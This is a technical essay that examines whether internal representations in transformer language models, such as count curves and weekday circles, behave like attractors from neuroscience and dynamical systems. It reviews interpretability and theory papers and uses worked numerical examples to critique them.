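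In Grant and colleagues' main version of the task, the recurrent networks kept a single count that rose during the first phase and fell during the second. Replacing this count with one from another sequence changed how many tokens they produced, but the same replacement had no effect on two-layer transformers. At every step, these transformers added +1 for each input token and −1 for each response token, and they stopped when the sum was zero. Some could partly rely on token positions, unless the training data made position uninformative. Grant and colleagues also prove that a transformer with too few attention layers has to work from the earlier tokens, so the result does not automatically extend to deep models.

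Results from large models are more mixed. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, asked models to count long rows of identical items. They replaced the internal states of the last 8 to 12 items with those from a row of a different length, left the text unchanged, and let the row continue. The model's answer often matched a count continued from the other row, whereas counting afresh from the text would have left the answer unchanged. The match occurred in 10 of 13 cases for gpt-oss-20b, 9 of 20 for gemma-4-26b and 7 of 18 for gpt-oss-120b. Replacing the states with those from a row of the same length changed nothing.

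These models evidently build on a running total at least some of the time. The replacement started at layer 8 in two models and layer 5 in the third, so it affected deeper layers than those in which Haiku counts characters, and it covered several items. Changing only the count direction at the final token rarely affected the answer, so the total seems to be spread over many positions. In a similar experiment on tracking objects as they swap places, gemma-4-26b undid the replacement in 38 of 39 cases when it could reason in writing first, because it went back over the history in the text.

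When a model writes a list before giving a total, its own text can also carry the count forward. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) moved the internal state from one item of such a list to the item before it. A Qwen model then skipped an entry in 24 of 30 trials, and a Gemma model did so in 21 of 30. *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse* (2026) found that in transformers that repeat their layers, one replaced state could determine all 24 later steps of a calculation.

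In a standard language model, later tokens cannot change the vectors at earlier positions, so a count stored in those vectors stays the same. A ring or line attractor, by contrast, has to keep regenerating its activity, which is why noise can make it drift. A persistent error is therefore possible in a transformer, but it would not by itself show that the transformer has an attractor.

### What the comparison with place cells claims

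Place cells are neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular location, and on a narrow track each one covers a short stretch. Boundary cells fire at a particular distance from a wall. Gurnee and colleagues compare the ten count features to place cells, and the features for the number of characters remaining to boundary cells. In both cases, a group of units with overlapping ranges covers a continuous quantity. They also note that the ranges widen at larger values, as they do when brains represent numbers, and that activity in both systems lies on a low-dimensional manifold. They say the analogies "are not perfect" and do not call the count curve an attractor.

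The comparison thus concerns which values make a unit active and doesn't explain what keeps it active. Firing patterns in the brain don't settle this question either. Burak and Fiete note that rival models of grid cells, in which each cell computes its response independently, produce the same kind of firing pattern without an attractor. They propose distinguishing the theories by disturbing some of the cells. In an attractor network, the whole population should either recover or shift together and stay shifted. If the cells work independently, the disturbed cells should stay misaligned with the rest.

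Calling Haiku's count curve an attractor implies that the count would survive if the heads could no longer attend to the current line, and that if someone moved the count along the curve, it would stay wrong at later tokens. The mechanism that Gurnee and colleagues found suggests that neither would happen, because heads in layer 0 build the count from the newline and the tokens after it.

Their paper simulates a dynamical system with attractive forces, but the simulation is not a model of how Haiku processes text. Each of 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions attracts its nearest neighbours in the sequence and repels the others. The points settle into a rippled curve like the one in Haiku, which helps explain why that shape is a good way to fit many ordered values into a few dimensions. The points represent the vectors for different counts, and the forces move them relative to one another.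 An attractor in the neuroscientists' sense would instead act on a single state as the model runs.

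## Could the layers of one forward pass form an attractor?

The residual stream at each position changes from layer to layer, so a forward pass contains a state that moves. Calling the weekday circle or the count curve an attractor could mean that the layers move this state toward the circle or curve. The definition of an attractor does not cover this case. A looser definition might, but calling the circle or curve an attractor would then say less about it.

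### Why the definition does not fit

The definition requires nearby states to approach the attractor as the number of steps goes to infinity, under a rule that stays the same at every step. A standard transformer has no such rule, because each layer applies its own map. Layer 6 may move a vector that layer 5 leaves unchanged. The number of steps is also finite. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers, and after the last one there are no further steps in which the vector could stay where it is.

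The lack of a shared map is the more serious problem. The sentiment classifiers described earlier read reviews of about 175 words, so in practice they also stop after a limited number of steps. But they apply the same F at every step, so F determines what they would do at step 1,000. A twelve-layer transformer has no thirteenth layer, and the first twelve don't determine what one would do, so there is no answer to whether a displaced vector would have returned to the circle with more layers.

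The answer also depends on what counts as the state. Attention makes the change at one position depend on the vectors at other positions. If the state is the vector at a single position, those other vectors are an input that changes from layer to layer, which the definition excludes. Treating the vectors at all positions together as the state avoids this problem because nothing new enters after the first layer, but the weights still change from layer to layer.

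### Depth as time

Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023), in *A mathematical perspective on Transformers*, treat the layer number as a time. They start from simpler networks in which each layer also adds its output to a running vector:

x(k+1) = x(k) + w(k) σ(a(k) x(k) + b(k))

Here w(k), a(k) and b(k) are the weights of layer k, and σ is a fixed nonlinear function. If each layer changes x only slightly, the layers resemble small time steps of a differential equation:

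dx/dt = w(t) σ(a(t) x(t) + b(t)), for t between 0 and T

Researchers call this a neural ordinary differential equation. With it, we can reasonably speak of a vector's speed and trajectory through the layers, but both obstacles remain, because the weights still depend on t and time still ends at T. By contrast, the earlier equation dr/dt = 1 − r has a fixed circle because t does not appear on its right-hand side.

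Geshkovski and colleagues describe such a network as a flow map, which takes each starting vector x(0) to its final vector x(T). Every such network has a flow map, whether or not its trajectories converge. To prove results about convergence, they hold the weights constant and let time go to infinity, so their theorems apply to a different network from the one that stops at T.

### Recurrent networks are feedforward networks too

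A better reply is that being feedforward does not by itself rule out the term "attractor". When a recurrent network reads a twelve-word review, it computes the same thing as a twelve-layer feedforward network whose layers all share the same weights and each take in one new word. *Hopfield Networks is All You Need* (Ramsauer, Schäfl et al., 2020) likewise describes recurrent networks as feedforward networks applied iteratively. If a recurrent sentiment classifier has a line attractor, the equivalent feedforward network can carry out twelve steps of line-attractor dynamics.

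This argument extends the term only to stacks with shared weights, because the shared map determines step 13. But it suggests a fair standard for layers with different weights, which is that they have nearly the same effect on the plane that contains the weekday circle. If they did, the transformer would behave within that plane like a recurrent network that runs for a few steps. "Attractor" would then be an approximation, much as it is for brain circuits that drift slowly.

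### Attractors for rules that change

Mathematicians also define attractors for nonautonomous systems, whose rule changes over time. Such an attractor is a sequence of sets, one for each step, and the map at each step carries the current set onto the next. *The Echo Index and multistability in input-driven recurrent neural networks* (2020) distinguishes two notions of attraction. In forward attraction, you start the system at a given step, and its state approaches the current set as you run it further into the future. In pullback attraction, you fix the step at which you look, and the state at that step approaches that step's set as you start the system earlier and earlier. *Time Dependent Saddle Node Bifurcation* (2016) describes a pullback attractor as the attractor for trajectories that began infinitely long ago.

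*Embedding Information onto a Dynamical System* (2021) points out that the two are not equivalent in general. Suppose the rule halves x at every step before step 0 and doubles it at every step from then on. A state that starts at 1 a hundred steps before step 0 shrinks to about 10⁻³⁰ by step 0, and at step 3 it is still only eight times that. Zero is therefore a pullback attractor. But a state that starts at 1 at step 0 moves away from zero and reaches 8 by step 3. *Asymptotic behaviour of dynamical systems with plastic self-organising vector fields* (2018) explains that a pullback attractor reflects a system's past, so we can't expect to learn much about the future from it.

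A forward pass has neither an unlimited future nor an unlimited past. We could imagine extra layers before the first, but the answer would depend on which layers we imagined. If the extra layers shrank all differences between vectors, the real layers would have a pullback attractor regardless of what they compute. If the extra layers changed nothing, every difference between the starting vectors would reach layer 1 intact.

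Contraction over a finite number of layers can be measured without imagining extra layers. A researcher can put two slightly different vectors into layer 1 and compare their initial distance with their distance after layer 12. For very small differences, the product of the layers' Jacobians along the way gives the same information. This comparison is well defined for any network, but it measures only how far apart the vectors end up. It doesn't show where they end up or whether they would stay there.

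The answer also depends on how the researcher measures distance, because transformers typically rescale each vector to a standard length. Suppose a layer adds (3, 3) to both (1, 0) and (0, 1). The results, (4, 3) and (3, 4), are still 1.41 apart. But the angle between them has fallen from 90 degrees to 16, and if we rescale both to length 1, they are 0.28 apart. A researcher who measures angles would report strong contraction, although the layer only added the same vector to both.

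### Three twelve-layer stacks

A stack can behave differently depending on whether its layers share a target, as simple arithmetic shows. The example again uses the circle of radius 1, with a vector that starts 0.3 outside it, at r = 1.3. Each stack has twelve layers, none of which changes the vector's angle.

Suppose first that every layer removes 30% of the error:

r ← r + 0.3(1 − r)

After twelve layers, the remaining error is 0.3 × 0.7¹², or about 0.004. Twelve steps of a ring attractor would do the same. The layers don't need identical weights, as long as they share the target. If six layers each removed 10% of the remaining error and the other six each removed 50%, about 0.0025 would remain, regardless of their order.

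Suppose every layer still removes 30% of the distance to its target radius, but the target increases by 0.2 with each layer, from 1.0 at layer 1 to 3.2 at layer 12. The table shows the radii of two vectors as they pass through these layers, one starting at 1.3 and the other at 1.0.

| Layers applied | Same target, start at 1.3 | Different targets, start at 1.3 | Different targets, start at 1.0 | Layers add nothing, start at 1.3 |
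|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.300 | 1.300 | 1.000 | 1.300 |
| 3 | 1.103 | 1.265 | 1.162 | 1.300 |
| 6 | 1.035 | 1.647 | 1.612 | 1.300 |
| 9 | 1.012 | 2.172 | 2.160 | 1.300 |
| 12 | 1.004 | 2.747 | 2.743 | 1.300 |

When the layers have different targets, the gap between the two vectors still falls from 0.3 to about 0.004, just as it does with a common target. But no state stays fixed from layer to layer. A vector at layer 5's target of 1.8 moves to 1.86 in layer 6, and putting the final vector back into layer 1 would move it from 2.74 to 2.22. A plot of many vectors with different angles would still show a tight circle after layer 9 and another of a different size after layer 12. So finding a tight circle at each depth, even one that the vectors converge on, does not show that any circle is an attractor in the ordinary sense.

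In *Random Quadratic Form on a Sphere*, Engel and Shalova (2026) prove that something similar happens in a stack whose layers change at random. Their model has no attention, reduces the MLP to a linear map with fresh random weights at every moment, and keeps each vector on a sphere. A single vector wanders over the sphere without favouring any direction, but two vectors that pass through the same random layers end up either together or exactly opposite each other. In a simulation, vectors from many starting points gathered by about time 5 at two opposite points, which then kept moving. Engel and Shalova call the pair a random attractor, in the pullback and forward senses defined above. They justify the random weights by noting that transformers have random weights before training, and their theorem describes the limit as time goes to infinity.

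### Why persistence is weak evidence

In the last column of the table, the layers add nothing, so r stays at 1.3. Every state persists, and the stack corrects no errors. Khona and Fiete consider a brain circuit like this, in which every possible state is neutrally stable. It could still integrate an input, but it could not correct errors or complete patterns, and it would have no protection against noise.

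A single neuron loses its activity within a fraction of a second, so if activity in a brain circuit lasts for seconds, something such as feedback from other neurons is probably renewing it.

Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so anything the layers don't overwrite is still there at the end. If a probe can decode "Monday" from the vector at layer 2 and again at layer 12, the layers in between may just have left that part of the vector unchanged.

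Eigenvalues can be misleading in the same way. A layer's Jacobian is the identity matrix plus the Jacobian of what the layer adds, so the eigenvalue is 1 in any direction the layer ignores, as it is along a ring attractor. But a stack of layers that adds nothing has an eigenvalue of 1 both along the circle and across it. Distinguishing a ring attractor from such a stack requires evidence that activations pushed off the circle move back toward it.

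In a transformer, a component can shrink even if no layer changes it, because of the rescaling. If the layers add so much in other directions that the vector triples in length, the unchanged component is only a third as large in the rescaled vector. Later layers might then have to strengthen it to keep it readable. But strengthening a component is different from correcting it, because a layer that doubled the whole weekday vector would also double any error in it.

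### Attention as one step of a Hopfield network

The closest formal link between transformers and attractors comes from Hopfield networks, which store patterns as point attractors. In the classical version from 1982, repeated updates lower a quantity called the energy until the state settles, ideally on the stored pattern most like the starting state. Ramsauer and colleagues devised a version for continuous values, with the update

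ξ ← X softmax(β Xᵀξ)

The vector ξ is the current state, and the columns of the matrix X are the stored patterns. Multiplying Xᵀ by ξ scores each pattern's similarity to the state. Softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and β controls how concentrated the weights are on the best match. The new state is the weighted average of the patterns.

Suppose the stored patterns are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the state starts at (0.8, 0.4), a corrupted version of the first. With β = 8, the weights are 0.961 and 0.039, so one update moves the state to (0.961, 0.039). A second update moves it to (0.9994, 0.0006), and further updates hardly change it. With β = 1, the first update gives (0.599, 0.401), and repeated updates lead to (0.5, 0.5), the average of the two patterns, so the network cannot retrieve either one.

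Attention uses the same formula. The query corresponds to the state, the keys are the stored patterns, and β is 1 divided by the square root of the number of entries in a key. So one attention step amounts to one update of a Hopfield network followed by multiplication by a value matrix.

Ramsauer and colleagues prove that repeating the update brings the energy to a stationary value as the number of updates tends to infinity. They also prove that if a pattern is well separated from the others and the state starts close enough to it, a single update lands very near the fixed point, with an error that shrinks exponentially as the separation grows. They wanted the single-update result because a deep network uses each layer only once.

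This shows that attention can clean up a corrupted pattern as well as a settled attractor network would, at least for well-separated patterns. It doesn't show that a transformer's state then stays at the clean pattern, because a transformer doesn't repeat the update. The value matrix generally turns the result into something other than a mixture of the keys, and the layer adds it to the residual stream instead of replacing the state with it. The next layer has different query and key matrices, so it compares a different query with different patterns. These patterns come from the tokens of the current text, whose vectors are also changing, so they aren't a fixed memory. According to *Modern Hopfield Networks with Continuous-Time Memories* (2025), the condition for an exact match with a single attention head is that the projection matrices are identity matrices.

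Even if a transformer did repeat the update, well-separated patterns would each produce a point attractor rather than together forming a ring attractor. For example, if the keys were seven such vectors, one for each weekday, each day would have its own point attractor.

This difference is easy to see in the Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine, a model of the hippocampus and neighbouring cortex that learns to predict what an animal will observe as it moves around. It repeats an attractor update until it has retrieved a memory. Whittington, Warren and Behrens (2021) show in *Relating Transformers to Models and Neural Representations of the Hippocampal Formation* that a single update, without its nonlinear function, is the same as attention without the softmax. They then built a transformer version of the model that uses attention for recall.

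In the transformer version, patterns resembling grid cells appeared in the position encodings, the vectors that mark where each observation belongs. Unlike a standard transformer, this model computes its position encodings recurrently, each from the previous one and the latest movement. The grid-like patterns therefore arose in the part of the model that carries a state forward in time, so they are not evidence that attention forms an attractor in a standard forward pass.

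### Theorems about clustering tokens

Some theorems do prove convergence in simplified transformers. Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023) showed in *The emergence of clusters in self-attention dynamics* that if the weights stay the same, tokens tend to cluster as time goes to infinity, at places that depend on the initial tokens. *A mathematical perspective on Transformers* treats each token as a particle on a sphere of radius 1, because rescaling fixes its length. In the simplest case, the query, key and value matrices are all identity matrices. Attention then moves each token toward a weighted average of all the tokens, with more weight on those most like it. The tokens quickly form a few clusters, which merge much more slowly until all the tokens are at one point.

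Suppose two tokens on a circle start at 20 and 50 degrees. They turn toward each other at equal speed and meet at 35. If both start 10 degrees further round, they meet at 45. Any state in which the tokens share an angle is a fixed point. Pushing them equally far apart has no lasting effect, but turning both together moves them to a new angle, where they stay. This idealised transformer therefore has a ring attractor in the full sense of the definition.

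However, this ring doesn't help much with the weekday circle. It holds a single direction that all the tokens share once the differences between them are erased, but a sentence that mentions both Monday and Friday needs two tokens at different places on the circle.

The ring also depends on the identity matrices, which treat all directions alike. *Two-Clustering Regime of Token Dynamics in Causal Attention* (Nguyen, Do et al., 2026) studies value matrices that stretch some directions more than others, in a model where each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. The tokens approach just two opposite points, along the direction the value matrix stretches most. Isolated fixed points replace the continuum, as they do in a perturbed head-direction model.

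Their theorem is especially relevant because it lets the weights change with depth. The value matrix must be symmetric and have the same eigenvectors at every depth. The weights must converge to a limit in which the value matrix's largest eigenvalue is positive, and the query and key matrices must have a particular block structure. The fixed eigenvectors make the result possible because they keep the two opposite points at rest under every layer. This is the continuous counterpart of the twelve layers with a common target.

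A common target may still not be enough. Nguyen and colleagues illustrate this with a ball on a hill whose top moves:

dx/dt = (1 − x²)(x − r(t))

The ball can rest at x = 1 or x = −1 wherever the hilltop r(t) is. If the hilltop stays still, the ball rolls down to 1 or −1, unless it starts exactly at the top. If the hilltop moves back and forth fast enough, the ball stays trapped between −1 and 1.

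Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions are unlikely to hold exactly in trained models, whose value matrices need not be symmetric or keep the same eigenvectors. Their model also leaves out the MLP and multiple attention heads of real layers. They ran one set of simulations with 200 layers and another with 5,000, whereas the smallest GPT-2 has 12.

Even a model that satisfies a clustering theorem can take a long time to reach its attractor. In a simulation in *Clustering in Causal Attention Masking* (2024), 200 tokens had formed seven clusters by time 150. The clusters then barely moved until at least time 500, although the theorem for that model predicts that all the tokens eventually meet at one point. If the stack of layers had ended at time 300, its output would have shown seven clusters and no sign that they would later merge. Clusters in the last layer of a trained transformer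 could likewise be an intermediate stage, or they could result from layers that have no common target.

### Adding the feedforward layers

Most of these theorems leave out the MLP, although it supplies much of what a layer adds to the residual stream. Álvarez-López, Geshkovski and Ruiz-Balet (2026), in *Perceptrons and localization of attention's mean-field landscape*, add an MLP with constant weights and study the limit of infinitely many tokens. They focus on the case where attention pushes tokens apart. An even spread of tokens over the whole sphere is stationary without the MLP, but stationary arrangements generally consist of separate points once it is added. This result describes how many tokens are distributed, so it does not establish whether one token can hold a value on a ring. Álvarez-López and colleagues also choose unusually symmetric weights so that the system always moves up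 or down an energy.

Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026), in *Feed-Forward Steering in Transformer Residual Dynamics*, come closer to the question of what happens to a single vector. They separate a vector's direction from its length, because only the part of an update at right angles to the vector can turn it. For a token surrounded by similar tokens, they approximate the turning as

du/dt = the part of Vu + Φ(u) at right angles to u

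where u is the vector's direction, V is the value matrix and Φ is the MLP. A direction that this rule leaves unchanged is a critical direction, and if nearby directions also return to it, they call it a "residual attractor". They prove that if attention alone has a residual attractor, a sufficiently weak MLP moves it slightly without destroying it. In trained GPT-2 and Pythia models, however, most of the candidate directions they found looked more like saddles.

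This use of the term is reasonable as long as it refers to the simplified rule, which Mudarisov and colleagues describe as a local approximation rather than a model of the whole network. This use still assumes that a vector can follow one layer's rule until it settles. In a standard transformer, the vector takes only one step under that rule before the next layer applies its own V and Φ. A residual attractor of layer 5 can keep attracting the vector in layer 6 only if layer 6 has one in nearly the same place.

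## What have studies found that describe transformer layers as attractor-like?

Several researchers describe the layers of trained transformers in terms of attractors. They tested prompts about fictional worlds, Wikipedia passages and photographs, but not circles of weekdays or months, so their results apply to those circles only as evidence about layers in general. They also use the term for different findings. In some studies, the vectors for related inputs gather in one region at a particular layer. In others, researchers changed a vector and the later layers reduced the change. A ring attractor would also have to keep a vector at its new position after someone moved it along the ring.

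### Prompts about one concept gather at one layer

*Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications* (Chytas and Singh, 2026) uses the word "attractor" most directly. Chytas and Singh gave Llama 3.1 8B prompts about *The Lord of the Rings*, Narnia, Star Wars and Harry Potter. "Who is Gandalf the Grey?" and "What is the significance of Mount Doom?" share few words, but by layer 24 of 32 the prompts about each world formed a separate cluster. Programming languages formed clusters at layer 19 and natural languages at layer 27.

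Chytas and Singh explain this with iterated function systems, which are sets of contractions applied repeatedly. Any starting set of points converges to the same final set, the system's attractor. They conjecture that the layers act as such contractions, with an attractor for each concept.

Their calculation is simpler. They average the vectors of a concept's prompts at one layer, choosing the layer that best separates the concepts, and call this average the concept's "attractor". But any group of vectors has an average, whether or not anything draws vectors toward it. When they combined English sentences from two datasets with different styles, the sentences formed two clusters, which they count as two attractors.

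They also fitted a map, φ(v) = Mv + t, that carries the prompts' initial vectors to their later positions when applied repeatedly. They required the map to be a contraction, which always has exactly one fixed point that all starting points approach, so the fit would produce an attractor from any data. For example, suppose two prompts in one dimension start at 0 and 1 and reach 5.0 and 5.1 by layer 24. A contraction that fits these positions has its fixed point at about 5.56. Neither prompt is at that point, and the real layers never repeat the map to bring them to it. If the prompts had instead moved to 5 and 7, the fitted map would still have a fixed point, even though the layers had doubled the gap between the prompts.

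The clusters exist, and the layers may well bring related prompts closer together. But, as in the stack with changing targets, vectors can converge while they all keep moving. Chytas and Singh note that the remaining layers keep processing a vector after it reaches its "attractor". To show attraction, they would have to push a vector out of its cluster and find that the following layers return it.

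The averages have practical uses. In one test, the model had to withhold what it had learned about certain fictional authors, and Chytas and Singh blocked answers whose vectors were too similar to an author's average. For the smallest set of authors, this cut the overlap with the correct answers from 97.67 to 0.48 on a 100-point scale, with no loss of general performance. For the largest set, the overlap was 19.54, worse than the 6.94 for a rival method that needs training. Subtracting the average vector of toxic text lowered a toxicity score from 71.6 to 37.7, although the rewritten text scored lower for quality. Adding the average for another programming language made the model translate code without an instruction to do so. These methods need a vector that distinguishes one concept from others, and they could work equally well even if no layer pulled anything toward that vector.

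### Moving the residual stream across a plane

In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) changed the model's internal state directly. They first recorded the last token's vector before attention and before the MLP in each of Llama 3.1 8B's 32 layers, which gives 64 "sublayers", and found the plane in which the vectors from 1,000 Wikipedia passages varied most. They then ran a single prompt, "I'm sorry, Dave. I'm afraid I can't do that," and "teleported" its vector to each point of a 10 × 10 grid in that plane. Arrows in their plots show where the next 12 sublayers, or six layers, moved it.

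The vectors recovered best when the researchers moved them at layers 7, 15 and 23, coming closer to the undisturbed path and differing less from one another. Vectors moved at layer 0 often ended up far from the path, and moving them at layer 31 had an even more drastic effect. Layer 31 is at the end of the stack, so those vectors had hardly any chance to recover. The poor recovery from layer 0 is more informative because those vectors still had nearly the whole network to pass through.

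This does not match the abstract, where Fernando and Guitchounts report attractor-like dynamics "in the lower layers". They also wrote in a forum post about the work that mostly the earlier layers moved the vector back, and that vectors displaced halfway up or later did not head for their original positions. They added that the trajectories had not returned to the normal path even by the end of the 64 sublayers. Their term "pseudo-attractor", from the paper's discussion, is therefore easier to defend than "attractor".

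The design also limits what can be concluded from a return. Teleporting replaced the whole vector, setting the 4,094 dimensions outside the plane to their averages, so a vector could move back within the plane without recovering anything else about the prompt. The researchers found the plane by pooling all the layers, so it probably reflects how vectors change with depth more than how inputs differ. And if they replaced only the last token's vector, attention could still read the earlier tokens. The vector might then move back because those tokens still determined its position, as the input did in the feedforward region of neurons described earlier.

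Fernando and Guitchounts acknowledge that such large jumps may not show how a model responds to subtler changes. A stronger test would use many prompts, make small changes without erasing the other dimensions, and follow the vectors to the last layer.

### Smaller pushes in language and vision models

In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) added vectors for concepts such as "origami" and "betrayal" to the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, then compared later layers with those of an undisturbed run. The cosine similarity between the disturbed and undisturbed vectors rose back toward 1, and the part of the difference along the added vector decayed roughly exponentially.

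Similarity could rise even if the layers don't correct the push. As in the earlier example of angles, layers that add the same vector to both runs can bring their directions closer together without changing the difference between them.

The decay along the added vector is better evidence, since such additions would not cause it. But the layers could also have rotated the difference without shrinking it. Some information about the added vector evidently survived, because the model could often identify which of ten sentences had received it. Its accuracy was as high as 88% when the vector was added in early layers, compared with 10% for guessing. To find out how much the layers remove, researchers would have to measure the full length of the difference at each layer and repeat the test with random vectors.

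The most thorough study of this kind is *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs* (Jacobs, Fel and colleagues, 2025), which examines vision transformers. These models divide an image into patches and treat each one as a token, usually with an extra "class token" that summarises the image. Jacobs, Fel and colleagues first tested whether a few repeated blocks could replace the whole stack of layers. They trained Raptor, a substitute for the vision model DINOv2 that repeats two or three blocks and has to reproduce the original's activity at every layer. Raptor classified 83.0% of test images correctly with three blocks and 81.2% with two, compared with 84.5% for the original.

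In DINOv2, a single update rule can approximate several neighbouring layers, which weakens the main objection to attractors in a forward pass, that the layers share no update rule. But the rule isn't quite constant, because each Raptor block also receives a code for the layer it is approximating. Each block also runs only a few times before the next one runs.

Jacobs and colleagues also found that vectors in the original model keep getting longer, which they say rules out ordinary attractors, so they looked for "angular attractors" among the vectors' directions. They compared each token's direction at every layer with its direction at the last layer. The similarity has to be 1 at the last layer, where each direction is compared with itself, but it had already levelled off near 1 in the late layers. Images of the same class also ended in the same region. When they added a small disturbance,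 the average path bent back toward the undisturbed one.

That is evidence of error correction, at least in direction, but the correction did not apply equally to all tokens. Late disturbances changed the class token's final direction more than early ones did, and this token also turned most sharply in the late layers.

### Changes that barely affect the output

In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) ran two prompts through a model and recorded the last token's vectors, A and B, after the first layer. They then replaced A with points on the straight line from A to B and measured how far each replacement moved the vector after the last layer.

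One pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words with "in" instead of "very". Moving the first prompt's activations part of the way toward the second's changed the output very little. A small further step changed it a great deal, and moving the rest of the way barely changed it. Prompts with similar meanings gave a more gradual transition. Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated passages from books, the jump was sharper in larger models and became sharper during training, while the output of models with random weights changed almost linearly. Several other model families showed similar results, but Gemma did not.

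Janiak and colleagues call the flat stretches of the curve "stable regions". These resemble the basins of separate point attractors, where many starting states lead to the same result. But the curve plots the output's movement as a fraction of the distance between the two prompts' outputs, so it can look flat even if the layers haven't removed the change. Suppose A and B are 1 apart after the first layer and their outputs are 100 apart. If the layers leave a shift of 0.2 toward B unchanged, the output moves by 0.2, or 0.2% of the distance to B's output. The curve looks flat although nothing has corrected the shift, and it jumps where the layers amplify differences. Measuring the shift's length at every layer would distinguish this case from real correction.

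An unchanged next token is also weak evidence that a disturbance has disappeared. In *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, Guda (2026) disrupted selected directions in the residual stream while models generated text. Disrupting the directions that varied most between prompts, excluding the predicted token's direction, changed the text immediately. Disrupting the next most variable group changed it only several tokens later.

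### What the layers do to very small displacements

Jacobians allow a more general check because they describe how a layer changes any very small displacement. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2026) computed them for every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B, using 1,000 Wikipedia passages. At every depth, some eigenvalues were larger than 1 in magnitude, so the layers stretch some displacements, though they shrink others.

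In Llama, layers 5 to 19 contracted most, but even there 17% to 30% of the eigenvalues were larger than 1. This partly agrees with the teleporting experiment, in which vectors recovered well from layers 7 and 15 and badly from layers 0 and 31. However, they also recovered well from layer 23, which is outside the 5 to 19 range.

About 98% of the eigenvalues came in complex pairs, so most displacements rotate as they grow or shrink. A displacement along a ring attractor would neither rotate nor change in size. But a ring attractor needs only one of Llama's 4,096 eigenvalues to equal 1, so these totals cannot rule out a ring attractor.

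Multiplying the Jacobians of all the layers gives the whole stack's effect on a small displacement. In Llama, this product had an "effective rank" of about 7, meaning that a displacement affected the final vector mainly in about seven directions. The effective rank was about 6 for Gemma and 42 for OLMo. Before training, OLMo's was 326, so training evidently creates most of this concentration.

Effective rank measures only how strongly the layers stretch some directions relative to others, so a low value does not by itself show convergence onto a small attractor. For example, a network that stretches one direction a hundredfold and leaves 99 others unchanged has an effective rank of about 1.1, even though it shrinks no displacement.

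Eigenvalues can also be misleading over a few steps. For example, the matrix with rows (0.5, 10) and (0, 0.5) has both eigenvalues equal to 0.5, so applying it repeatedly eventually shrinks every displacement. But the first step turns (0, 1) into (10, 0.5), which is about ten times as long. The displacement does not fall below its original length until the eighth step. A transformer applies each layer's matrix only once, so the eventual shrinking may never happen. Fernando and Guitchounts found strong non-normality, the property that allows this temporary growth, in Llama's early and middle layers. When they removed it from the Jacobians and kept the eigenvalues, the effective rank of the whole stack rose from about 7 to 45.

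Each Jacobian was computed for a single token, so the results leave out attention to the rest of the text, which could undo or spread a displacement. The totals also combine thousands of directions, so they don't show what happens in the plane of a particular circle.

Kayal and Dashti (2026), in *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces*, fitted one matrix to all the layer transitions in a model. In the interior layers of seven models, it explained about 99% of the variation in the next layer's vector. Most of this accuracy came from the residual stream carrying the old vector forward, so the matrix doesn't supply the shared update rule that a transformer lacks. In a comparison on Qwen2.5-3B, the matrix had an average error of 19%, while predicting no change had an error of 24.5%.

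The matrix also predicted each layer from the true vector at the layer before, which kept errors from building up. In the vision study, when Jacobs and colleagues trained Raptor only to predict one layer ahead in this way, it classified 3.9% of images correctly. Training it on its own outputs as well raised this to 72.7%, before further improvements. A matrix that predicts single steps well may therefore be poor at predicting where a long run would end.

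### Rotations and zig-zags

Other measurements suggest that vectors do not simply settle. Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) plotted the value of each entry in the residual stream against its rate of change. The entries made an average of 10.7 rotations over the 64 sublayers. The researchers compare these rotations to unstable periodic orbits, but any quantity that rises and falls repeatedly traces loops in such a plot, moving right while it increases and left while it decreases. The result may mean little more than that a typical entry went up and down about ten times. Many of the loops also spiralled outward, whereas a limit cycle would draw nearby states back to the same loop. Each loop describes a single entry, so it does not correspond to movement around a weekday circle.

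*The Geometry of Thought* (Anderson, 2026) reports that paths "zig-zag" instead of flowing smoothly toward attractors. These paths run from token to token rather than from layer to layer. Anderson took the last layer's vector at each token while two Llama models wrote out their reasoning on legal, scientific, coding and mathematical problems. The cosine similarity between one step and the next averaged about −0.4, so each step tended to partly reverse the one before.

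Unrelated vectors would give a similar result. If a, b and c are independent random vectors of similar length, centred on zero, the steps between them are b − a and c − b. Both steps contain b, but with opposite signs, so their cosine similarity averages about −0.5. A value of −0.4 could arise largely because successive tokens call for different predictions, so it is not good evidence for or against attraction between layers.

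### Does a displaced vector stay where it is put?

The studies that come closest to the definition of an attractor provide evidence of clustering, error correction or both.

| Study | Do related inputs gather? | Do later layers reduce a push? |
|---|---|---|
| Chytas and Singh | Yes, at a chosen layer | Not tested |
| Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) | Not tested | Partly, within one plane and for one prompt |
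| Hahami and colleagues | Not tested | Probably, along the added vector |
| Jacobs and colleagues | Yes, in direction | Yes, in direction and on average |
| Janiak and colleagues | Similar prompts seem to share a region | Unclear, since they measured only the final vector |

None of these studies shows that a vector moved from one place on a ring to another stays there through the remaining layers, as a ring attractor requires. In the teleporting experiment, the displaced vectors tended to move back toward one path.

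The vision result comes closest to attractor-like behavior, because most tokens' directions hardly changed in the late layers. But a direction can settle because the vector has grown, even if the layers keep adding as much as before. Adding a vector of length 1 at right angles to one of length 10 turns it by 5.7 degrees, while the same addition turns a vector of length 50 by only 1.1 degrees.

The vectors Chytas and Singh added affected the text the model wrote, so the later layers evidently did not cancel them. But layers that left the vectors unchanged would produce the same effect.

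A repeating substitute such as Raptor would allow a more direct test, because researchers could keep running its last block past the point where the original model stops. They would first have to decide how to set the layer code, which has no value for layers beyond the original's last. The result would also describe Raptor rather than DINOv2, which stops after its last layer.

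## Do models that repeat their layers, or feed on their own text, have attractors?

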